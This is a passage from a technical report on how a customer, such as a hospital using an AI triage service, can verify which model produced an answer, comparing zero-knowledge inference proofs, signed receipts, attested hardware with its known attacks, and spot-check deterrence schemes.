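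The classifier's time of 2.2 seconds is for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, a 224-by-224 X-ray would take just under two minutes on one core, and a 1,024-by-1,024 one about 38 minutes. The hospital could probably accept either delay, at least when investigating a disputed score.

### FlashProve

Two announcements in the second half of 2026 claimed much faster proofs for large language models, and one came with code. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other organisations. FlashProve proves that the model behind a commitment generated a given reply using integer arithmetic and a deterministic rule for choosing tokens.

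The test model was a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores proved about 110 tokens per second and needed about 290 gigabytes of main memory. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 on one. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove as many.

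At that rate, one H100 could prove 100 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 16 minutes, so it could easily keep up with the hospital's daily X-rays if the triage model were of a supported type. A year's proofs would take up about 685 gigabytes. A hospital could afford that much storage, and its provider could afford 290 gigabytes of memory.

Proving every answer from a mass-market chatbot would still take a great deal of computation. Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text as a prompt in vLLM, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Generating text is often three to five times slower than processing a prompt, so compared with generation, the figure might be closer to 14 to 24 times.

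Such a provider could still limit its proofs to disputed answers. Integer arithmetic is exact, so the provider could rerun the model months later and get the same witness, as long as it had kept the weights and the full request. It wouldn't have to store activations, but it would have to serve the integer version of the model to customers from the start.

FlashProve is better documented than most of its rivals, and outsiders can inspect the prover and two verifiers, but its speed figures come from Anthropic. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, that honest proofs pass, and that the proofs keep the weights secret. The soundness theorem also covers a slow verifier written in Lean but not the fast C++ verifier, although the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the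 Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights.

### A vendor's 53 tokens per second

Attestable makes a similar claim with much less evidence. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* describes it as an Israeli startup founded by three mathematicians in 2025. In August 2026, Attestable reported proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, on one H100. The test used one sequence of 16,000 tokens, so the proof would take about five minutes if the rate applied to the whole sequence. With four shorter sequences at once, the rate was 77 tokens per second.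 The proofs were 4.6 to 8.3 megabytes, and checking one took 157 to 648 milliseconds.

noze went through the company's technical post and found that it labels these "alpha results". The model's matrix products use 8-bit integers, while the post says that the proof covers the non-linear steps in floating point. The post claims 100 bits of security, meaning that forging a proof should take about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. But it doesn't name the proof system, give the parameters that determine its soundness or say how much memory the prover needs. On 12 August, noze found nothing public that would let an outsider repeat the tests, and Infobae reported in November that Attestable had not released its code.

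FlashProve makes Attestable's speed more believable, since it reaches a similar rate on the same kind of chip, but it doesn't show that Attestable's proofs are sound. A flawed proof system can be fast because it skips checks that would catch cheating, and nobody outside the company can rule that out from the published details. The claim may well be true, but a hospital shouldn't accept these proofs as evidence until someone has reviewed the system.

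### FlashProve-Next

Despite its name, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is a separate project by an independent researcher. Song tries to avoid converting the model to integers. The provider runs the model in floating point as usual and records its activations. After answering, the provider commits to this record, and a hash selects random blocks of the computation and random steps of text generation. The proof then shows that each selected block is correct to within rounding and that each selected token follows the promised sampling rule.

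The commitment covers the weights, the number formats, any hidden system prompt and the sampling rule, so it comes much closer to covering the whole served system than a commitment to the weights alone. But the proof shows only that the provider holds a record that produced this answer, in which the steps outside tolerance account for less than half of the compute and less than half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule.

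If half of the blocks were bad, one random check would miss them with probability ½, and 105 checks would all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success, and Song's overall bound is 2⁻⁴⁰. There is no guarantee below the 50% threshold, and Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still be accepted. Lowering the threshold to 10% would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

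These defaults are designed to catch a provider that saves money by sending whole requests to a cheaper model, which makes nearly every block wrong. They suit the hospital's dispute poorly, because the change that matters there could be a single "no" before "collapsed lung". Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output. Song also excludes an attack that sets the activations for the earlier text to zero above an early layer, which could save about 70% of the work of reading a long prompt. Nobody has measured how this attack affects the quality of the answers.

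The largest demonstrations also lack some of the protections. The main result, an 8-mebibyte proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450.2 seconds on a graphics card with 84 gigabytes of memory. It relied on an outside party to supply the random seed and had a weaker error bound of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Song says it has yet to be shown that this faster prover keeps the weights secret. A proof for a 30-billion-weight model took only 1.49 seconds, but the parts of the weights it used were public. These results do not yet provide a private proof for a large closed model.

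Song reports no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. Even if those blocks were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6 per million blocks. A proof that checked 100 blocks could then fail for an honest provider about once in 6,000 answers, compared with Song's target of one in a million. The code is public and includes 696 definitions and theorems in Lean, but Song produced both the Lean proofs and the measurements.

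### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof covers only what happens to *x* after it enters the circuit. Before an X-ray reaches a triage model, software typically resizes the image and adjusts its contrast. If the provider does this outside the circuit, the proof could be valid even if the image was badly processed. Likewise, a proof about the classifier alone would pass for the diabetic-eye system that lost its scaler. The hospital could prepare the images itself or require the provider to include that step in the circuit.

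A system prompt needs similar treatment. If it is part of *x*, the hospital can see it. If the provider keeps it secret, the proof has to include a commitment to it. Otherwise, the provider can change it between requests. The proof usually doesn't cover routers and filters.

For generated text, the hospital needs to know which tokens the proof checks. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request. Earlier tokens then count as input, so a cheaper model could have written them. The developers also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed, so a customer has little reason to accept a check of only one token. If the model samples tokens randomly, the proof must also cover the seed and the rule for drawing tokens.

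The integer version may also behave differently from the model the hospital assessed. Ticong reports that the developers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with FlashProve's integer model, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The two versions may still be similar, because even if they agreed on 98% of tokens, a 300-token reply would match completely only about once in 400 times. The developers also offer a looser rule that accepts some tokens other than the top choice, but a proof under that rule excludes fewer substitute models.

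NanoZK's tiny change in perplexity is more encouraging, but it is only an average. The safest solution is for the hospital to assess the same integer version of the model that the provider serves. Rounding could then no longer explain a mismatch.

Soundness bounds don't cover programming errors. Wang calculates that a false claim about a 32-layer model would pass NanoZK with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. A mistake in the code that builds the circuit, such as a missing equation, is far more likely than that and could let a prover change an answer freely.

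### Proofs of evaluation

The company could publish a commitment to a model that costs less to run and call it version 4.1. It could then send a valid proof with every answer, because each answer would come from the committed weights. The hospital would know that the same model had answered all year, but not that it was the model from the original assessment.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues propose verifying a model's test scores with zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no exchange of messages. The provider runs the model behind a commitment *c* on a test set, proves that the model produced each output, and packages the proofs into a statement that the model achieved a certain score. A user can later challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from the same weights. South and colleagues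 demonstrated proofs of evaluation for several kinds of model, including small transformers and convolutional networks, which are common in image classification.

For example, the provider might make a commitment *c* to version 4.1 of its model and then prove the model's scores on 300 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. If the model marks 285 of them as urgent, anyone can check that the model committed to in *c* marked 95% as urgent. If the proof for the injured patient's score contains the same *c*, the same model produced that score. The proofs do not reveal the model's weights.

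A proven score can still mislead if the provider chose 300 obvious cases or trained the model on the test images before committing to it. The hospital should therefore choose the images itself and reveal them only after the provider has published *c*. It could use its ordinary assessment for this by requiring a proof with every answer and checking that the commitment never changes. At FlashProve's speed, proving 2,000 test requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one graphics chip a little over five hours.

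The link lasts only as long as the commitment does. FlashProve's setup covers about 16 million requests. The provider then has to repeat it, and the new commitment would probably have a different value. At 100 requests a day, the hospital would never reach that limit alone, but a service handling a million requests a day across all its customers would reach it in about 16 days. The provider would then have to prove that the old and new commitments are to the same weights, or repeat the proofs of evaluation.

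## Signed receipts and attested hardware

A provider that can't prove which computation it ran can still sign a statement about it, with almost no extra computation. A receipt is a record, signed by the provider, that says which model answered which request. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about the software and data loaded on a machine. If the chip is sound, the provider's staff can't make it sign a false statement.

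Signed receipts and attested hardware are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "attestation" for both. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a receipt format for language-model services and calls each receipt an "attestation". But an ordinary server can sign these receipts, and they don't show what software the server was running.

### What a receipt signs

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a receipt called a seal. The provider's signature covers the exact bytes of the answer, along with:

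- the model's identifier and the provider's name;
- a random number that the customer sent with the request;
- a hash of the request as the provider received it;
- the time of signing;
- the signature algorithm, the key used and the provider's entry in a public register.

The hospital's software would generate the random number, send it with the patient's X-ray and keep a copy of both. When the answer arrived, the software would verify the signature, check that the random number matched, and compare the hash with one computed from its own copy of the request. A seal taken from another patient's answer would contain the wrong random number.

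The request hash lets the hospital detect whether its request was changed. Without it, an intermediary could swap in another patient's X-ray, forward it with the hospital's random number, and return a correctly sealed answer about the wrong image. Flores treats a mismatched hash as something to report, not as grounds to reject the answer, because intermediaries often add instructions or retrieved documents for legitimate reasons. A hospital could reasonably be stricter and send any image with a mismatch to the urgent list.

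Guan's format also includes signed hashes of the request and the answer. The customer can choose whether the request hash covers the whole request, everything except named fields such as a tracking number, or only named fields. The last option also records which of the named fields were absent. If the hospital named temperature as a covered field but didn't set it in the request, a gateway that quietly added a temperature of 1.5 would cause a mismatch.

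Guan's example receipts have no separate field for the model. The signature covers the whole response, including any model name in it, but that name may be as vague as the one in the hospital's log.

The two proposals also differ on formatting. Guan converts the data to a standard form before signing it, so changes in spacing or field order don't invalidate the receipt. Flores signs the exact bytes served, because two programs that standardize text slightly differently could disagree about whether a signature is valid. Flores's choice seems safer for evidence that must hold up in court, but any software that reformats the answer in transit will invalidate the signature.

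A receipt is quick to check. In Guan's tests, the median checking time was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds in five scenarios. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated provider and no language model, so they show that the format works but not how it would perform in a large service.

### Streamed answers

Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. A signature on each piece would not reveal whether someone had removed or reordered pieces. Guan instead links them in a chain of hashes. Leaving out some fixed labels, the chain is

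*c*₀ = hash(request commitments), *c*ᵢ = hash(*c*ᵢ₋₁, hash(*i*, piece *i*)).

The provider signs the last value. If the pieces are "no", "collapsed" and "lung", removing "no" changes every later value, so the signature no longer matches.

An answer that stops early can be just as misleading. "No collapsed lung on the left" may be cut off before the text that reports one on the right. In Guan's format, a stream that ends without its final signature counts as truncated, even if an earlier signature covered the part that arrived. Flores has the provider sign both before the text starts and at the end. The hospital can therefore reject an unexpected model before showing a doctor any text, and can tell a broken connection from an answer whose origin failed the check.

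### Gateways and resellers

Suppose the hospital reaches the triage service through a gateway that adds a safety instruction to each request. The provider then signs a hash of a request the hospital never sent. Guan handles this with a chain of smaller receipts. The gateway signs a statement that it turned request A into request B, and the provider signs a receipt for answering request B. The hospital checks both signatures and confirms that the chain starts with its own request.

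Answers work the same way. If the gateway removes the patient's name from the explanation, the provider's signed hash of the original answer and the gateway's signed record of the change link the original to the version the hospital received. The hospital learns who changed the answer but may not see the original. The receipts also don't show that the change was reasonable, since a gateway could sign a change that deleted the word "no".

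Flores lets an intermediary pass on the provider's seal unchanged, which makes substitution by resellers harder. A reseller that promises version 4.1 but buys answers from a cheaper model can forward that model's seal, which identifies the cheaper model. It can also try to forge a seal, which requires the provider's secret key, or remove the seal and hope that nobody objects.

To deal with missing seals, Flores has providers declare in a public register whether they seal every answer. If the triage provider has declared that it does, an answer without a seal fails the check. The register also lists the provider's models, endpoints and public keys. A registrar signs the register, and the provider publishes a hash of its keys under its own domain. Forging keys for a provider that does this would require both the registrar's signing key and control of the domain.

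This protects the hospital well against a dishonest reseller if the hospital checks the seals and the developer issues them honestly. It offers much less protection against the developer.

### False receipts

Flores and Guan both acknowledge that the triage provider could run version 4.0 on the patient's X-ray and sign a valid receipt for version 4.1.

A receipt can also be false by accident. If the signing software copies the model name from the request or the router's settings, a misrouted request still gets a receipt that names the intended model. During Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, receipts produced this way could have been wrong for weeks. The server that runs the weights should therefore supply the identifier.

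Even a false receipt is useful to the hospital. If the hospital had only a model name in its log, someone might argue that its staff had edited the log or that the name was just a label. The receipt shows that the provider made a specific claim about this patient's answer. If server records or a former employee later reveal that version 4.0 was running, investigators have a signed false statement to compare with that evidence. The provider also can't say after the injury that the request went to a trial version outside the contract.

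A provider commits itself to less when its receipts use broad model names. A receipt for "triage-4" would be true whether version 4.0 or 4.1 answered. Flores recommends a separate identifier for each fixed set of weights, but doesn't require one. A hash of the weights would be more precise, and the hospital could require one in its contract.

A provider can also disown old seals by reporting its signing key stolen. This invalidates every seal made with that key, including those from before the reported theft, because a thief can put any date on a seal. But an outsider can't tell a real theft from one that a provider invents after an injury. Flores advises anyone who may need a seal later to keep the result of the original check and a copy of the register used for it. The hospital could then show that the key was in good standing on the night of the X-ray, though the provider could still claim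 that the theft had already happened.

*The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) proposes another receipt for AI output. Its format, *Crovia Seal v1* (2026), has optional fields for witness signatures and for proof that the receipt appears in a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no deletions. A log entry from that night would make it hard to backdate the receipt or replace it later, but would not show that the receipt was accurate.

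None of these formats is a standard. Flores's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many internet standards. The current draft is dated 7 August 2026 and expires on 8 February 2027. Flores's stated aim is the standards track, but that doesn't mean that the organisation has endorsed the draft. It replaced *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), which the organisation's website listed as an individual document with no publication stream. En Nakhai's draft was also an individual one, due to expire on 6 November 2026.

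### Attested inference, step by step

Attested hardware addresses the problem of false receipts by taking the statement out of the hands of the provider's staff. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe a service that combines a TEE on the main processor with one on the graphics chip. For the triage model, it would work roughly as follows:

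1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the server. The hardware protects its memory, so even the server's own operating system can't read or change what is inside.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures it, which means hashing its core software and start-up settings. A small program covered by that measurement then checks the disk, which holds the rest of the operating system and the inference program.
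3. The virtual machine opens an encrypted channel to a graphics chip running in its own protected mode.
4. The inference program hashes the weights and makes sure that the name "triage-4.1" always refers to weights with the same hash.
5. The program creates a pair of keys. The secret key stays in protected memory.
6. The processor signs a report containing the measurements. The report must also be tied to the public key, usually by including a hash of it.
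7. The hospital's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker and that the measurements match the published program. It then opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the secret key can complete, and sends the X-ray.

The hospital should also send a fresh random number for the processor to include in the report, so that the provider can't replay an old report.

The inference program must be public for this to work, because someone has to inspect it and calculate its expected measurement. The weights can remain secret. Anyone can compute the hash of an open model, but the hospital can check only that a closed model's hash stays the same. As with zero-knowledge proofs, the hospital should therefore run its original assessment on the attested service and check that later answers come with the same hash.

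Providers have their own reasons to use this hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes designs in which the key that decrypts the weights is available only to a machine with the right attestation. A developer can then run its model in another company's data centre without showing that company the weights. The document also aims to protect user data in a similar way, so that only the customer and the model can read a request. A provider that has built such a system for secrecy might therefore already have most of what the hospital needs for attribution.

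### From loaded weights to one answer

An attestation report describes a machine, and the investigators need to know about one answer. The connection between them can break in several places.

If the measured program accepts any weights the provider gives it, the report can be accurate but give no useful information about the model. To prevent this, the program must either contain the expected hash of the weights or include their actual hash in a statement signed with its secret key. If the program has loaded two models, such as versions 4.0 and 4.1, a list of hashes doesn't show which one scored the patient's image.

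Large services often end a customer's encrypted connection at a gateway, a machine that distributes requests to many servers. If the gateway is outside the protected area, the provider can show the hospital a report from a server running the promised model and send the X-ray to a different server. The hospital therefore has to confirm that its encrypted connection uses the key in the report. Image preparation and filters can also change the result if they run outside the protected area. The same problem arises when a zero-knowledge proof covers only the model.

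The measurements also describe the software as it was loaded. Attestation can show that this software is the published version, but it may have bugs, and an attacker who exploits one later may change what the software does without changing the report.

Even if the hospital checks everything correctly on the night, it may have little evidence to show a court. Both ends of an ordinary encrypted connection share the keys that protect the messages, so the hospital could have forged the provider's replies. The inference program can solve this problem by signing a receipt with its secret key. The receipt contains hashes of the request, the answer and the weights that produced it. The hospital keeps it with the attestation report that contains the matching public key.

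Guan suggests combining the two in this way. The receipt links the request to the answer, and the report shows that the published program held the signing key. The provider's staff cannot then sign a receipt for version 4.1 while running 4.0, unless they find a flaw in the program or defeat the hardware.

### What attested hardware costs

Cai and colleagues measured the cost of a TEE for Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip, using vLLM as the serving software.

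| Measurement | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16.2% |
| Tokens per second, in total | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15.4% |
| Tokens per second, in total | 64 | 971 | 943 | −2.9% |

The last row matters most to a provider, because it normally serves many customers at once and charges by the token. The hospital would barely notice the difference, because at single-request speeds a 60-token explanation would take about 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5. Zero-knowledge proofs of language models add far more overhead, even in the fastest systems.

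Zhou and colleagues cite another study of the same generation of Nvidia chips, in which overhead was below 7% for most language-model queries and approached zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the remaining overhead came from encrypting data as it moved between the processor and the graphics chip. This may explain why Cai and colleagues found a larger slowdown for single requests. An 8-billion-weight model does relatively little work per token, so the fixed overhead makes up more of the total time.

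These figures may not hold for the largest models. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, ten times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100, so it has to be spread over many chips, and the traffic between them needs protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their design, and Cai and colleagues took their measurements on a single graphics chip.

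### Who has to be trusted

Cai and colleagues say that with attestation, the customer trusts the hardware maker's integrity instead of the provider's honesty. In practice, the hospital has to trust several parties. The processor and graphics chip may come from different companies, and a mistake by either could expose the computation. Both chips run firmware, low-level software that the hospital can't usually inspect. Someone competent must also have reviewed the inference program.

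The arrangement depends on signing keys, and each report's signature traces back to a secret held in the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could forge a report if this secret leaked or if the hardware measured software incorrectly. Checking the report more carefully wouldn't expose a forgery signed with a real key, because it would look the same as a genuine report.

Who has physical access to the servers also matters. A triage company that keeps them in its own building can open them, and it has the strongest motive to hide a substitution. If it rents machines from a large cloud company, its staff normally can't touch them. The hospital then has to trust the cloud company, which has much less to gain from a false triage record. The hospital also has to know where the machine is, and a report that identifies only the chip and its software may not show that.

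### Attacks on the hardware, and the vendors' replies

Attacks published in 2025 showed that custody is a practical concern. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, which affected recent Intel and AMD servers. An attacker with physical access and control of the server's operating system could recover secrets from protected memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. On Intel machines, these secrets included attestation signing keys, which let anyone holding them produce a valid report for software that had never run in protected hardware. The attack also undermined the protection of Nvidia graphics chips, which depends on a trustworthy processor beside them. WireTap and Battering RAM, announced a few weeks earlier, exploited similar access to servers with an older type of memory.

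Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to stop such physical attacks. This position makes sense for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers and curious administrators, but it is much less reassuring for a hospital whose provider owns the servers. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, is stricter for the most dangerous models. At its two highest security levels, it requires a TEE to include protection against physical attacks.

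AMD responded differently to RMPocalypse, a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich also published in October 2025. The flaw was in how AMD processors set up one of their memory protections. An attacker who controlled only the server's software could use it to fake an attestation. AMD accepted it as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates. Attestation reports can include the firmware version, so the hospital's software can reject servers that haven't installed such a fix, as long as someone keeps the list of acceptable versions up to date.

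Attested hardware gives strong evidence of which model answered when the risk is that a provider quietly cuts costs or misconfigures a router. If the provider is willing to tamper with its own machines, the evidence is only as strong as the controls on who can access them. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because its soundness doesn't depend on who owns the computer.

### What customers can buy

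Attested computing is widely available for rent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list products from the three largest cloud companies, Amazon (Nitro Enclaves), Google (Confidential VMs with Confidential Space) and Microsoft (Confidential VMs). These provide some of the necessary guarantees, but the triage company would still have to write or adopt a public inference program, tie the weights to the program's attestation report, and supply the hospital with software to check that report. Smaller companies, including Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems, sell ready-made attested access to open models.

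Some consumer services also use this approach. Zhou and colleagues describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which combines hardware attestation with published software images and keeps no user data after answering. In November 2025, Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, to run its closed Gemini models for certain features on Pixel phones. Both services exist mainly to keep users' data private, and neither company sells its service as a way for business customers to find out which weights produced a particular answer.

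No general public service for closed frontier models appears to give each customer a receipt linking an answer to an attested hash of the weights. Anthropic has helped publish a design for much of the hardware side, but the design is meant to provide secrecy, and publishing it doesn't commit the company to offering attestation to customers. A hospital that wants this evidence today is more likely to get it from an open model, or from a specialised provider willing to build the service on rented hardware.

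## Whether partial guarantees are enough

A hospital that can't get an attested receipt for every answer could check a few answers and penalise the provider for any substitution it finds. These checks would miss most substitutions, but a provider that expects to lose more from penalties than it gains from substituting models has no reason to do it.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formally defined this idea for protocols in which several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. Cryptographers usually assumed either that the parties follow the rules but try to learn each other's inputs, or that they will break any rule. Protocols that protect against the second kind of party are inefficient. A covert adversary falls in between, because it will break any rule, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many companies,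 which can't risk the bad press.

Aumann and Lindell measure protection by a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. Much of the deterrence in their main protocol comes from spot checks. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one. If one of ten copies is bad, there is a one in ten chance that it is the copy left unopened. They say explicitly that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating.

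### Checking one answer in a hundred

Suppose the provider substitutes another model on a random share ρ of requests. The hospital checks a random share *q* of the answers, using a method that recognises every substitute, and the provider commits to its records before learning which answers the hospital will check. Each request then exposes the provider with probability *q*ρ, so the chance of at least one detection in *n* requests is

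1 − (1 − *q*ρ)ⁿ.

If *q* and ρ are both 1%, each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the provider. Reaching a 90% chance of detection takes about 23,000 requests, by which time the provider has substituted about 230 answers. At 100 X-rays a day, 23,000 requests take about seven and a half months.

A provider that substitutes less often goes undetected for longer, but on average it doesn't make more substitutions before it is caught. Each substituted answer has the same chance *q* of being checked, so the expected number of substituted answers, up to and including the first one caught, is 1/*q*, which here is 100 whatever ρ is. At this hospital, reaching that point would take about 100 days on average if ρ were 1%, and nearly three years if ρ were 0.1%. Only more checks, or better ones, would lower the expected number. If the method recognised only half of the substitutes it checked,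 the expected number would double to 200.

A buyer might accept this, because on the earlier figures 100 X-rays include 0.2 collapsed lungs on average, and the substitute would miss about 0.11 more of them than version 4.1 would. Hospitals can limit the damage further by sharing their results, so that the first to detect a substitution warns all the others. If 1,000 hospitals each checked 1% of their answers without sharing the results, together they would receive about 100,000 substituted answers before each had caught the provider.

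An injured patient has much less reason to be satisfied. There is a 99% chance that nobody checked that patient's answer, and catching the provider on a different answer doesn't show which model scored the patient's X-ray. Under Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition, a cheater who is caught gains nothing from the attempt. They compare weaker definitions to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. In a hospital, later checks can't meet the strictest definition because doctors have already relied on the score.

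### How large the penalty has to be

Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, write the provider's decision as an inequality. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − *P*) · *G* < *P* · *L*,

where *P* is the probability of detection, *G* is the gain from cheating and *L* is the penalty. If *P* is 1%, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. Suppose the cheaper model saves five cents per X-ray. Any penalty above $4.95 per detected substitution would then be enough, and losing the hospital's contract would cost the provider far more than that. Even sparse checks should therefore deter a provider that only wants to cut costs.

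Penalties can't deter accidents, because a provider that doesn't know it is misrouting requests has no decision to make. The checks may still find the fault, but slowly. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, a hospital checking 1% of its answers would need 125 days on average to find an affected one, about four times as long as the fault lasted. Penalties are also a weak threat to a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name. Chan and colleagues address this by having the provider deposit money in advance, as EigenAI does.

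It can also be unclear whether a failed check deserves a penalty. A mismatch may come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft about treaties between rival states. If the provider can plausibly blame a malfunction, the deterrent weakens. If the other side treats every mismatch as a breach, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. At the hospital, checking 1% of answers means 365 checks a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest provider would fail three or four of them, about as many as the real substitutions the checks would find if ρ were 1%. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing on a series of further disclosures that continues until both sides know the cause of a mismatch.

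The hospital may also have to convince a court. According to *Calling Out Cheaters*, a party that detects cheating in the basic covert model can't prove it to a judge. The paper proposes a certificate of cheating that the party can publish and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), which credits the idea to Asharov and Orlandi, says that the lack of such proof keeps covert protocols out of many practical settings. A statistical flag has a similar weakness, because the provider can dispute how the auditor collected the answers. A signed receipt for version 4.1, combined with a rerun of that version that gives a different score, comes closer to a certificate because a court's expert can repeat the rerun.

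### What a hospital can deploy by itself

Most of the stronger checks need the provider's help. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences, including ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect customers against the provider. All ten need the provider's cooperation. Eight are protocols for running a model on data that the provider can't read, and the other two are confidential graphics chips and the proof system zkLLM.

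Of the 20 defences aimed at providers, customers could deploy only six by themselves. Five of these disguise sensitive words in a prompt, which helps with privacy but not attribution. The sixth, model equality testing, was the only check of model identity in the corpus that customers could run alone. Because it needs reference weights, the hospital could use it only to look for drift in the closed triage model.

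The corpus is not exhaustive. Earlier sections described other tests that customers can run, such as the rank-based test and API-TAIL, though these also need the weights. Deployability was one of the two dimensions on which Zhou and colleagues' coders agreed least. Still, the finding about the ten mechanisms is hard to dispute, because a customer can't make someone else's server produce a proof or an attestation.

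In September 2026, Ansari rated seven verification mechanisms by how close they are to commercial use, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The last column below gives an assessment of how much each would help the hospital.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Use in identifying the model that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Near-term | Strong, if the hardware is sound |
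| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires R&D | Strong |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Strong, if the hardware is sound |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning traces | Deployable | Limited, because outsiders can't verify them independently |
| Reports of capability tests | Deployable as plain reports; signed or proven results require R&D | Describes the model tested, not the one that answered |
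| Logs of retrieved documents | Deployable | None |
| Visible reasoning | Deployable | Little |

The hospital needs the mechanisms in the first three rows, none of which is rated deployable. The ratings measure whether commercial technology exists, not how trustworthy its evidence is. "Near-term" means roughly two to three years, and "requires R&D" roughly five to ten. Ansari says the technology for attested inference already exists and attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions. If vendors offered it, he would consider it adequate against a dishonest operator of medium capability, which seems to describe a triage company.

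Ansari's rating of zero-knowledge proofs predates FlashProve and now looks too pessimistic, though FlashProve is still a prototype. A second rater independently assessed seven of the 20 mechanisms in his wider study and agreed with him on five. The second rater considered the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning, one step further from deployment than Ansari did.

### Attested hardware with spot proofs

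Combining methods could cover some of their individual weaknesses, but there is little direct evidence on how well combinations work. Zhou and colleagues found no study in their corpus that evaluated how mechanisms at different layers of a service work together.

Chan and colleagues combine attested hardware with occasional zero-knowledge proofs. The user accepts an attested answer immediately, but the provider must later produce proofs for a random selection of answers. A provider that has extracted the hardware's signing key and uses it to forge attestations could therefore still be caught. Anyone who reruns the computation and gets a different result can also dispute the answer within a set period.

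Chan and colleagues say that users have to trust the hardware and at least one honest watcher. To rerun an answer, a watcher would need both the weights and the request. The triage company keeps its weights secret, and the design encrypts requests so that only the protected hardware can read them. Unless the hospital appoints an auditor with access to both, only the random proofs would expose a provider that had compromised the hardware.

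The published algorithm also checks fewer answers than its headline rate of 1% suggests. It selects a batch with 1% probability and then checks one answer from it, so each answer in a batch of 100 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. For nearly all answers, nothing else tests the soundness of the hardware, so that is the weakest remaining assumption.

The time that proofs add depends on the proof system. Chan and colleagues, at the company DGrid AI, report an average delay of 0.8 seconds in simulations. But they also estimate that a proof for a 7-billion-weight model takes more than 1,200 seconds, and proving 1% of answers at that speed would add at least 12 seconds to the average. *DiFR* cites a much longer estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model, assuming a separate proof for every token. Proving 1% of such answers would take more than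 four hours of computing per answer served. At FlashProve's reported speed, proving 1% of 1,000-token answers would take about 0.09 seconds per answer served.

### Receipts with later re-execution

Cankaya's design separates recording evidence from evaluating it. Simple devices on the provider's network hash all the traffic, and the provider stores the underlying data. Later, the verifier picks random samples, and protected machines inside the provider's facility rerun them. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater has to anticipate future checks as well as current ones.

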